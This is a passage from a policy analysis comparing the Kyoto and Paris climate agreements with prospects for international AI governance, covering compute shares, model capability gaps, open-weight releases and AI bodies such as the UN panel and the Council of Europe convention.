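All 36 countries that took part fully in the first commitment period (2008–2012) met their targets, according to Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen's *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016). Nine of them needed permits or credits from abroad to do so. This is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because many targets were easy and a deep recession began in 2008. A better test compares emissions with what they would have been without the treaty.

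In *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019), Nada Maamoun estimated Kyoto's effect by comparing countries that had targets with a group of countries that did not, weighted so that the two groups' past emissions were similar. By this measure, Kyoto reduced the emissions of the countries that ratified with targets by about 7%. Almer and Winkler applied a related method to individual countries in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017) and found very little evidence of any reduction.

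Aichele and Felbermayr also found that domestic emissions fell by about 7%, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012). But when they included the carbon emitted in making each country's imports, the countries with targets had not reduced their emissions, because they imported more carbon-heavy goods. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), they estimated that Kyoto targets raised the carbon content of imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

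Maamoun and the two economists therefore agree about what happened inside the members' borders. They differ on whether it helped the atmosphere, which Maamoun's study did not set out to measure. Leakage would also make the 7% overstate the treaty's effect. If factories moved from members to the comparison countries, the treaty raised emissions there and widened the gap between the two groups without an equal benefit to the climate.

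The leakage finding also has weaknesses. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so rich countries would have bought far more Chinese goods in those years even without a climate treaty.

The 2012 study used membership of the International Criminal Court to separate Kyoto's effect on emissions from other causes. Countries that had joined the court were also more likely to have accepted Kyoto targets, and court membership cannot directly change a country's emissions. This method works only if governments that like international courts do not also adopt other climate policies, and some of them probably do.

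Taken together, the studies suggest a small reduction inside the treaty and an uncertain one, possibly zero, in the world as a whole.

### The United States or China?

The arithmetic of the targets supports blaming the American absence for Kyoto's failure, but the treaty also set no limit on China's emissions. China ratified it in 2002, and its annual carbon dioxide emissions rose by roughly 6 billion tonnes between 1997 and 2012. Böhringer and Vogt expected the original treaty to require the United States to cut its annual carbon dioxide emissions by about 2 billion tonnes. American emissions later grew more slowly than forecast, so the actual shortfall was about half that.

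Full American compliance would therefore have offset at most a third of the growth in China's emissions. Which state was pivotal depends on the target. The industrialised countries could not make a substantial net cut without the United States, given the surplus emission allowances in the former Eastern bloc, and no agreement could stop the world total from rising without limiting China's emissions.

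The two gaps also had a common cause. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments. China and other developing countries replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first, so an agreement that satisfied one side would probably have lost the other.

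Böhringer and Vogt offer another explanation for the American decision. They estimated that the concessions roughly halved the cost of compliance, from $92 to about $49 per American per year, but opinion surveys suggested that voters would not pay even that much. If they are right, a different design could have kept the United States in only by asking very little of it.

Defenders of the treaty answer that its negotiators meant the first targets as a start and expected developing countries to take on more later. On this view, the American refusal did its worst damage after 2005, because nobody could ask China for a limit while the richest emitter had none. This argument is reasonable and fits the later history. Canada withdrew in 2012, when it was far above its target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for the second period, which covered only around 15% of world emissions. But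 all four countries had also complained that China had no limit, so the decline in participation is not enough to separate the effect of the American refusal from the effect of China's exemption.

Based on the evidence, the absence of the United States explains most of the loss in promised emissions cuts but much less of the rise in global emissions.

### Paris lets each country set its own target

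The Paris Agreement replaced shared targets with pledges that each party sets for itself. Parties submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress. They are legally required to have a pledge but not to meet it, and they face no penalty for missing their targets. This approach removed the division that had kept China free of limits and given the Senate its reason to object. It also let President Barack Obama join without seeking the Senate's approval.

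Like Kyoto, the Paris Agreement needed 55 countries and 55% of emissions to enter into force, but Paris counted the whole world's emissions. In the official list, China had about 20% and the United States about 18%. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. If both had stayed out, the other countries would have had 62%, and Russia, which had 7.5% and did not join until 2019, would have held a veto, as it had over Kyoto.

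Paris therefore began with both great powers as members, which Kyoto never had in any useful sense. The agreement would also remain in force if they left. Its drafters barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years and required a further year's wait after notice, so the withdrawal Trump announced in June 2017 took effect only in November 2020. Biden rejoined by letter on his first day in office. The second exit was quicker because the three-year bar had expired. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the underlying UN climate convention, which a country must belong to before it can join Paris.

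Voluntary targets make it easy to leave the Paris Agreement and return. With a binding target, the United States would have needed the Senate's approval each time it joined, so it would probably never have been a member. But voluntary targets also mean that membership puts little pressure on any country.

Some economists would use trade to put pressure on countries that stay out. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. No climate treaty has done this, although Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that negotiators considered several trade provisions in an early draft of the Paris Agreement. They also note that Nordhaus assumed outsiders would promise not to retaliate, and that such a promise is not credible. A great power can do more harm by retaliating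 than most countries can.

In laboratory games run by Barrett and Dannenberg, players could link free trade to contributions to a public good. Groups tried this more often when one player could impose the link alone, but they frequently failed to coordinate. Requiring a majority to approve the link first made attempts less common but more successful, and left players better off overall. Games with students cannot show how the United States or China would react to a tariff, but these suggest that having one government act alone is a poor way to begin.

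### Did other countries follow the United States out?

After the United States withdrew from Kyoto, Australia stayed out for six more years and other members demanded easier terms. Pickering, McGee and colleagues compared the US withdrawals from Kyoto and Paris in *The Impact of the US Retreat from the Paris Agreement* (2018). They judged that the first had weakened the climate regime and that the second would not necessarily do the same. One legal reason is that a country leaving Paris does not give any other country a veto, so the remaining members did not have to make concessions to save the treaty.

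Sælen, Hovi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How US Withdrawal Might Influence Cooperation under the Paris Climate Agreement* (2020). They simulated countries that adjust their pledges to what others promise and do. In their simulations, keeping warming below 2°C was unlikely in any case, and even a temporary American absence made it considerably harder. The damage came first from American emissions, but the effect on other countries' emissions was larger in the long run. That result depends heavily on how much governments copy each other. If they set their targets mostly for domestic reasons, the damage is largely limited to the United States' own emissions.

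The first exit somewhat supports the more hopeful view. No other country left, and China, Japan and South Korea announced dates for net-zero emissions in the autumn of 2020, just before the American withdrawal took effect. But they may have expected the United States to return, and a government can make a promise for 2050 or 2060 without having to do much soon.

Governments' behaviour has been mixed since the second exit. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), about two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. Those pledges would reduce global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping warming below 2°C would require a cut of about 24%, and UNEP's lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C would require 45%.

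Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group that grades governments' policies, singles out Canada and New Zealand, along with the United States, for rolling back climate action. India and China, meanwhile, are building renewable power at a record pace. The group finds that global action has stalled for five years. The United States was in the Paris Agreement for nearly all of that time, so its second exit cannot be the main reason.

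### What the American exit cost

ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if every country kept its promises, 0.1°C more than UNEP projected a year earlier. UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. Anne Olhoff, lead author of the UNEP report, said the change in US policy would probably add 0.1°C by the end of the century.

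Climate Action Tracker calculated that removing the American pledges adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. UNEP's similar figure adds little support to this estimate, because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data. Both figures also assume that the United States would otherwise have kept its pledges, which American policy since 2001 gives little reason to expect. UNEP's projection based on current policies is still 2.8°C.

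American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP attributes this to rising demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. Emissions rose even though the United States was still a party to Paris throughout that year, so the formal exit did not cause the increase. The same election led to both the change in American energy policy and the notice to leave. The increase was only about 0.2% of the world total of 58.4 billion tonnes.

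The indirect effects are harder to measure and may be larger. The United States cancelled about $4 billion of promised payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that American diplomats were also trying to make other countries pull back. A projection that only removes the American pledge includes neither effect.

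Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming* reports that in 2025 UNEP expected lower emissions in other countries to outweigh the American reversals in the coming years. The figures for 2025 are not enough to tell whether UNEP was right. World emissions fell by about 0.1 billion tonnes, but only because emissions from land and forests fell, partly due to a quieter fire season, while emissions from fossil fuels kept rising.

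Whether the Paris targets can be met without the United States depends on the year. The United States produces about a tenth of the world's emissions. If it made no cuts, other countries could still reduce global emissions 24% by 2035 by cutting their own by about 27%, which would be harder but not impossible. China produces more than a quarter of emissions, so if it made no cuts, all other countries would have to cut theirs by about a third to reach the same global cut.

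As the target approaches zero, every large emitter and many medium-sized ones become pivotal. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. If the United States still emitted as much carbon dioxide then as it does now, other countries would have to remove about 5 billion tonnes from the air every year, on top of eliminating their own emissions.

### The treaty or the price of solar panels?

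Paris has survived. It lost its richest member twice but kept almost everyone else, and its parties still meet and file pledges. Supporters' main evidence that it is also effective is that warming forecasts have improved. When governments adopted the agreement, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming, according to UNEP text in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. On current policies it is now heading for 2.8°C. UNEP gives the agreement a key role in this change, as reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

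The size of the improvement is uncertain. An Associated Press report in Newsday put the earlier path at about 4°C, which would make the gain roughly twice as large or more. Some changes from year to year reflect new methods. A third of the 0.3°C fall in UNEP's projections in 2025 came from a change in how it calculates them, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

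Emissions are firmer evidence. They grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by about 0.8% a year since. The slowdown began at roughly the right time for the Paris Agreement to have caused it. But over the past decade emissions rose in 124 countries and fell in only 63, although nearly all of these countries were parties to the agreement.

Governments on course to meet their pledges are not strong evidence that the treaty works either. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj noted in a 2026 commentary on the UNEP report that these countries typically chose targets much weaker than the emissions levels they were already heading for. The same selection objection applies to the landmine ban's record.

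Cheaper technology explains more of the slowdown. Since 2015, wind and solar power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and clean sources met all of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. The price of solar panels fell by about four-fifths between 2009 and 2015, before the Paris Agreement was adopted. German subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese factories brought down the cost. China built those factories largely to develop an export industry, a reason it would have had without a climate treaty.

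In Barrett's scheme, cheap solar power resembles a single best effort. Once a few countries have paid to develop it, everyone can buy it, including countries that reject every climate agreement, and an American withdrawal cannot take the technology away. This may be the main reason the second exit has done less visible harm than the first refusal did to Kyoto. At the time of that refusal, most countries still regarded cutting emissions as purely a cost.

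Climate policy and technology are hard to separate, though. Germany's subsidies were partly a climate measure, and Kyoto gave European governments a reason to keep paying for expensive panels. Paris may have encouraged investors by making it likely that most governments would keep tightening their rules. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but those policies are domestic, and nobody has measured how many of them governments would have adopted without Paris.

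The treaty's contribution is therefore plausible but unproven, and probably smaller than that of cheaper equipment. Low prices alone have not been enough. Solar power was cheaper than ever in 2025, but the United States burned more coal that year because demand for electricity was rising and its government favoured coal. A binding limit might have prevented that, but the United States would not have joined a treaty that had one.

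## Who holds frontier AI capability

The United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power but produces about 10% of its greenhouse gas emissions. Its absence would therefore be much harder to make up for in an AI agreement than in a climate treaty. The American lead in AI looks larger when measured by money and much smaller when measured by the number of finished models.

### Where the chips are

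Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% went to China, including chips made there, and the remaining 18% or so went to other countries.

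These estimates rely on customs records, which work well because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and export them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because its companies depend more on weaker chips.

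Customs records may not show where chips end up, because smugglers can move them on after they arrive. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. If the 10% figure for China's share left out every smuggled chip, the true share would be about 13%, or 17% at the top of the range.

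An older method adds up the large computing clusters that researchers can identify. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same split as the UN panel, 75% for the United States and 15% for China. That dataset covers only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures on the two countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China's systems are poorly documented in public.

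National totals also don't show how many chips a country has in one place, which matters for training the largest models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

They identified cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much computing power it could cool in each building. Then they used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

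The Horinger data centre alone is weak evidence about China as a whole. Two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed it, and by August 2026 it had received only about 11% of the supply of Huawei's main AI chip. The commentator Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China. Customs records would assign those chips to the neighbouring countries.

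Counting data centres is less useful, because a small server building counts as much as Colossus 2. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It bases this estimate on sales of chips from five companies, including Huawei. The figure is close to the share of compute located in the United States, but it includes data centres that the five American companies own abroad and excludes those that other companies own in the United States.

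OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google, and also uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, whose AI division is a competitor. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A country's share of compute is therefore a better guide to what it could train than to what it is training now.

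### What the money buys

The gap in investment is much wider than the gap in chips. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reproduced in *US vs China*. These figures leave out much of the money the Chinese state directs to the industry and most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. Worldwide capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year.

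Revenue gives a similar result and doesn't have that problem. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

But the United States has a smaller lead in the models themselves. In March 2026 its best model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of China's best on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote them. These votes measure the quality of a chatbot reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of whether a model can work alone for hours.

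### How far apart the models are

Most other comparisons measure the gap in time, by finding when a closed model first did as well as a given open-weight model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap in capability between the two countries.

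*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the date because they grow every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

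Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index between January and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. UK AISI, its British counterpart, put the same model four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

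The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel found, a model three months ahead can handle tasks 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and one nine months ahead can handle tasks 2.4 to 4.8 times as long. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and a group of countries around the G7 "at parity" in AI models. That rating is fair for a customer who wants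 a good, cheap model, but less so for a government worried about the most dangerous capabilities.

The gap between American and Chinese models may also be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. According to Parekh, the US government and American developers moved in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the use of American models' answers as training material, all of which had helped Chinese companies keep up. China's position as the second holder of frontier AI has therefore depended partly on the United States.

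These estimates cover only publicly available models. Developers have stronger models than the ones they release, and Raschka notes that some may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, the real gap is wider than estimated.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model in any country, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A government that later bans the model can enforce the ban only on copies within its jurisdiction.

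The claim that two states hold frontier AI is therefore true only of the newest systems. By Raschka's measure, anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026 had a model about as capable as the best one on sale at the start of September.

That can be enough to do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

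Open weights also weaken the link between a country's chips and its models, so a country can have most of the world's chips without controlling which models run on them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are giving Chinese models a way to spread.

Downloading an open model does not make a country a frontier developer, because serving a large model to millions of people still takes a data centre and building its successor takes far more compute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore modify these models much more easily than they can reproduce them.

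The supply of new open models is also concentrated. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists 14 key releases between the start of 2024 and August 2026, of which eleven were Chinese and three were American. The last release it lists from any other country is Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, everyone else would keep the existing models but would soon fall further behind.

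### Does the company or the government decide?

The table groups the main developers by home state and by how they usually distribute their most capable models.

| Home state | Mostly closed | Mostly open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Amazon (Ergo), Nvidia (Nemotron) |
| China | ByteDance | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax |
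| France | | Mistral |

Meta has released many open-weight models but does not fit neatly in either column. A company's home state can also be a poor guide to where it works. Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory of the American company Google, has its headquarters in London. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but that only one of the activities they track takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four of these activities, while its companies hold one position. They stress that neither being home to the companies nor hosting the activities is enough to give a government control.

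In the United States, companies make most decisions about what to train, when to release it and whether to publish the weights. The government can overrule them but has done so selectively. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. The government has intervened much more in the chip trade, where export controls affect how much compute other countries can get.

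Companies also act against their government's aims when no law stops them. Bresnick argues, for example, that the spread of Chinese models on American infrastructure undermines President Trump's technology policy. But a home government can usually bar its companies from working with an organization it strongly opposes, as the United States has done with the International Criminal Court.

### What a regime would still cover

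The table shows how much of the world's compute an AI agreement would cover without the United States, without China, and without both, if every other country joined and complied. The last row uses the assumptions in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* that China will have 15% of the world's compute in 2031, Europe 5%, and other countries outside the United States 11%.

| Measure of compute | Without the United States | Without China | Without both |
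|---|---|---|---|
| Added since 2022, by location | 28% | 90% | 18% |
| Known AI supercomputers in 2025, by location | 25% | 85% | 10% |
| Assumed for 2031, by owner | 31% | 85% | 16% |

An agreement without China would cover most of the compute and all the leading closed models, but not the best open-weight ones. An agreement with China but without the United States would cover about a quarter of the compute, and the models it covered would be between three and ten months behind.

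Without the United States and China, the remaining countries would have up to 18% of the compute but almost none of the leading models. The two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by Poleg.

The 18% is also a generous estimate, because it includes data centres that American companies own in other countries, and possibly chips that smugglers have since taken to China. Members could still regulate the data centres on their territory, but the owners could move new projects elsewhere.

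The other countries do have chips, though. Stanford's report puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and their 18% share is about 3 million, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Those chips would probably be enough to train a frontier model if they were in one place and free to use, but they are spread across dozens of countries, and most are already in use for other work.

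### Could anyone else catch up?

A country that wants to reach the frontier has to aim well beyond today's largest data centre. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If a country began a copy of Colossus 2 now and built it in two years, the record would be about eleven times today's when it opened.

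That trend may slow, because the largest site cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If the largest site grew only that fast, the record would still be six times as high after two years.

Europe has skilled researchers and a long history of public supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that France and Germany had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 21 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2031. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. To compete at that scale, Europe would have to devote a large part of its total capacity to one project.

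The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, but cheap energy lowers the cost of AI compute only modestly. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the cost of supplying AI compute in 85 countries. Costs differed by only 12–20%, because most of the cost is hardware, which sells at world prices. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel out that difference. Gulf governments can pay for their own projects, so finance may matter less to them, but security matters more. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

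Staying a few months behind the frontier is much easier than reaching it. Chinese developers have stayed that close with perhaps 10–17% of the world's compute, though with help from American chips and models. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. A group of middle powers could go further by pooling their chips and starting from the best open weights, and could plausibly have a model less than a year behind the leaders within a year or two. They would still depend on someone else's releases unless they also paid to train that model's successors.

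## AI bodies formed with one or both powers outside

Governments now discuss AI in several international bodies. The United States, China or both have either stayed out of each one or opposed its work. None of these bodies can order a developer to change a model or stop training one. The table shows what each body can do and the two powers' positions on it in late 2026.

| Body or process | What it can do | United States | China |
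|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Publish assessments and hold discussions | Rejects global governance of AI, but sent officials in 2026 | Supports both |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Bind states that ratify it | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Issue non-binding principles | Did not sign in 2026 | Did not sign in 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Draft a treaty, if no member objects | Opposed a treaty mandate in 2026 | Takes part |
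| World AI Cooperation Organization | Coordinate rules, fund training and computing | Outside | Founder |
| Pax Silica | Coordinate supply chains under a non-binding declaration | Founder | Outside |

### The UN panel and dialogue

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel on AI, similar to the one on climate change, and regular policy talks that would draw on its findings. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote but did not. The compromise text, which CSIS describes as a "minimum common denominator", leaves out military uses of AI.

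The American position hardened within a month. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". According to CSIS, no other country objected to the UN plan. China's vice foreign minister supported it and argued for rules that all countries develop by consensus, which would dilute American influence.

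The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It presented its first report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first session of the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities, according to IISD, which reports on UN meetings: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

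The United States stayed away from the dialogue's launch in 2025, but it sent working-level officials to Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. This is a small change, and it may reflect only a wish to put the American case to a large audience.

Both bodies are working despite American opposition, but that opposition has lowered expectations for the dialogue. In July 2026 Brookings held a private discussion of the summer's AI summits. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything of substance in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. They agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in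 May 2027, while the panel's mandate runs for three years.

However, the other governments may not want what supporters of AI safety want. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping poorer countries build and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Even with full American support, the dialogue might therefore have spent most of its time on access to AI and little on limits.

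The panel needs the American government less than the dialogue does, because scientists can assess published evidence without anyone's permission. But they lack information that only developers have, so an American law requiring disclosure would help the panel more than an American delegate would. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

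American companies have been more willing than their government to join UN initiatives. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, which also includes heads of state and UN agency chiefs and met for the first time in July. But the commission's priority is helping the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That work brings the companies customers and doesn't restrict their freedom to train models, so their membership is poor evidence that they would accept limits.

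A separate series of AI summits has had more contact with both powers. The United States and China both signed the declaration of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed but the United States refused. The series has hosts planned through 2028, but *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that it still relies on informal arrangements, an agenda set by each host and an improvised secretariat. Most of these weaknesses were present while the United States was still signing the declarations, so American refusal cannot explain all of them.

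### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first AI treaty meant to bind its parties. States that ratify it promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, to assess risks, and to give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. The convention does not cover national defence.

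The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it on the first day, as did Britain, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in 2025. China took no part. CSIS groups the convention with other international steps by the Biden administration that its successor appears to have turned away from. The United States is very unlikely to ratify it under a president who opposes global regulation of AI.

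Neither the United States nor China can block the convention, because it takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, and no state's ratification counts for more than another's. Its rule for taking effect is closer to the landmine ban's than to Kyoto's.

The United States influenced the text. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but it can choose whether to apply the same obligations to companies or address private-sector risks in another way. American negotiators were among those who wanted this choice. As at Kyoto, governments loosened a treaty partly to suit the United States, which may still not become a party.

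Much of what remains in the convention does not depend on the United States or China. If a member's police or welfare office uses AI to make decisions about people, the member can protect those people whatever other governments do. The convention does not apply to the training of a frontier model in California or Hangzhou. Its separate effect will also be hard to measure, because it has no court and many of its European signatories must follow the EU's AI Act anyway.

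### Military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed each summit's closing document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

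The A Coruña document, which is not legally binding, sets out 20 principles. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. Signatories also agree to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

The American refusal seems to have discouraged other countries. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that governments unsure of their future relations with the United States find it hard to sign principles that it might oppose. Delegates gave Reuters a similar explanation. But the text also contained more concrete policies than those of earlier years, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing them. One summit is too little evidence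 to tell how many of the missing signatures were due to the United States and how many to the text.

A UN vote three months earlier suggests that allies do not simply follow the American lead. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation said the resolution risked being a first step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

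That resolution asked for little more than discussion, including a three-day meeting of member states in 2026, while the A Coruña principles described how a country's own armed forces should behave. The two cases suggest that American allies will vote against the United States to keep discussions going but are more careful about commitments that affect their militaries. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, gave another reason for caution when he said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only ones to keep them.

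JURIST reported that the United States and Russia blocked a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026. They were able to do so because the talks took place in a forum that requires consensus, the same one Canada had left to negotiate the landmine ban. In A Coruña, by contrast, the United States could refuse to sign but could not stop 35 other countries from signing.

There is no sign that any of these processes has slowed the military use of AI. Horowitz and Kahn note that armed forces are already using new AI tools in Ukraine and Gaza, while the UN talks remain as slow as they have been since the 2010s. They still want middle powers to continue the REAIM summits regardless of how much the two great powers take part, and they think it would be a mistake to wait for American policy to settle. Most armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely, and they can teach each other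 that without American or Chinese help.

### The Chinese and American groupings

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is to have its headquarters. Any state can join. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's account of its functions. The organisation is meant to coordinate rules (for example, on how to classify the risks of large models), run a fund for training and computing in developing countries, and organise joint work against deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks.

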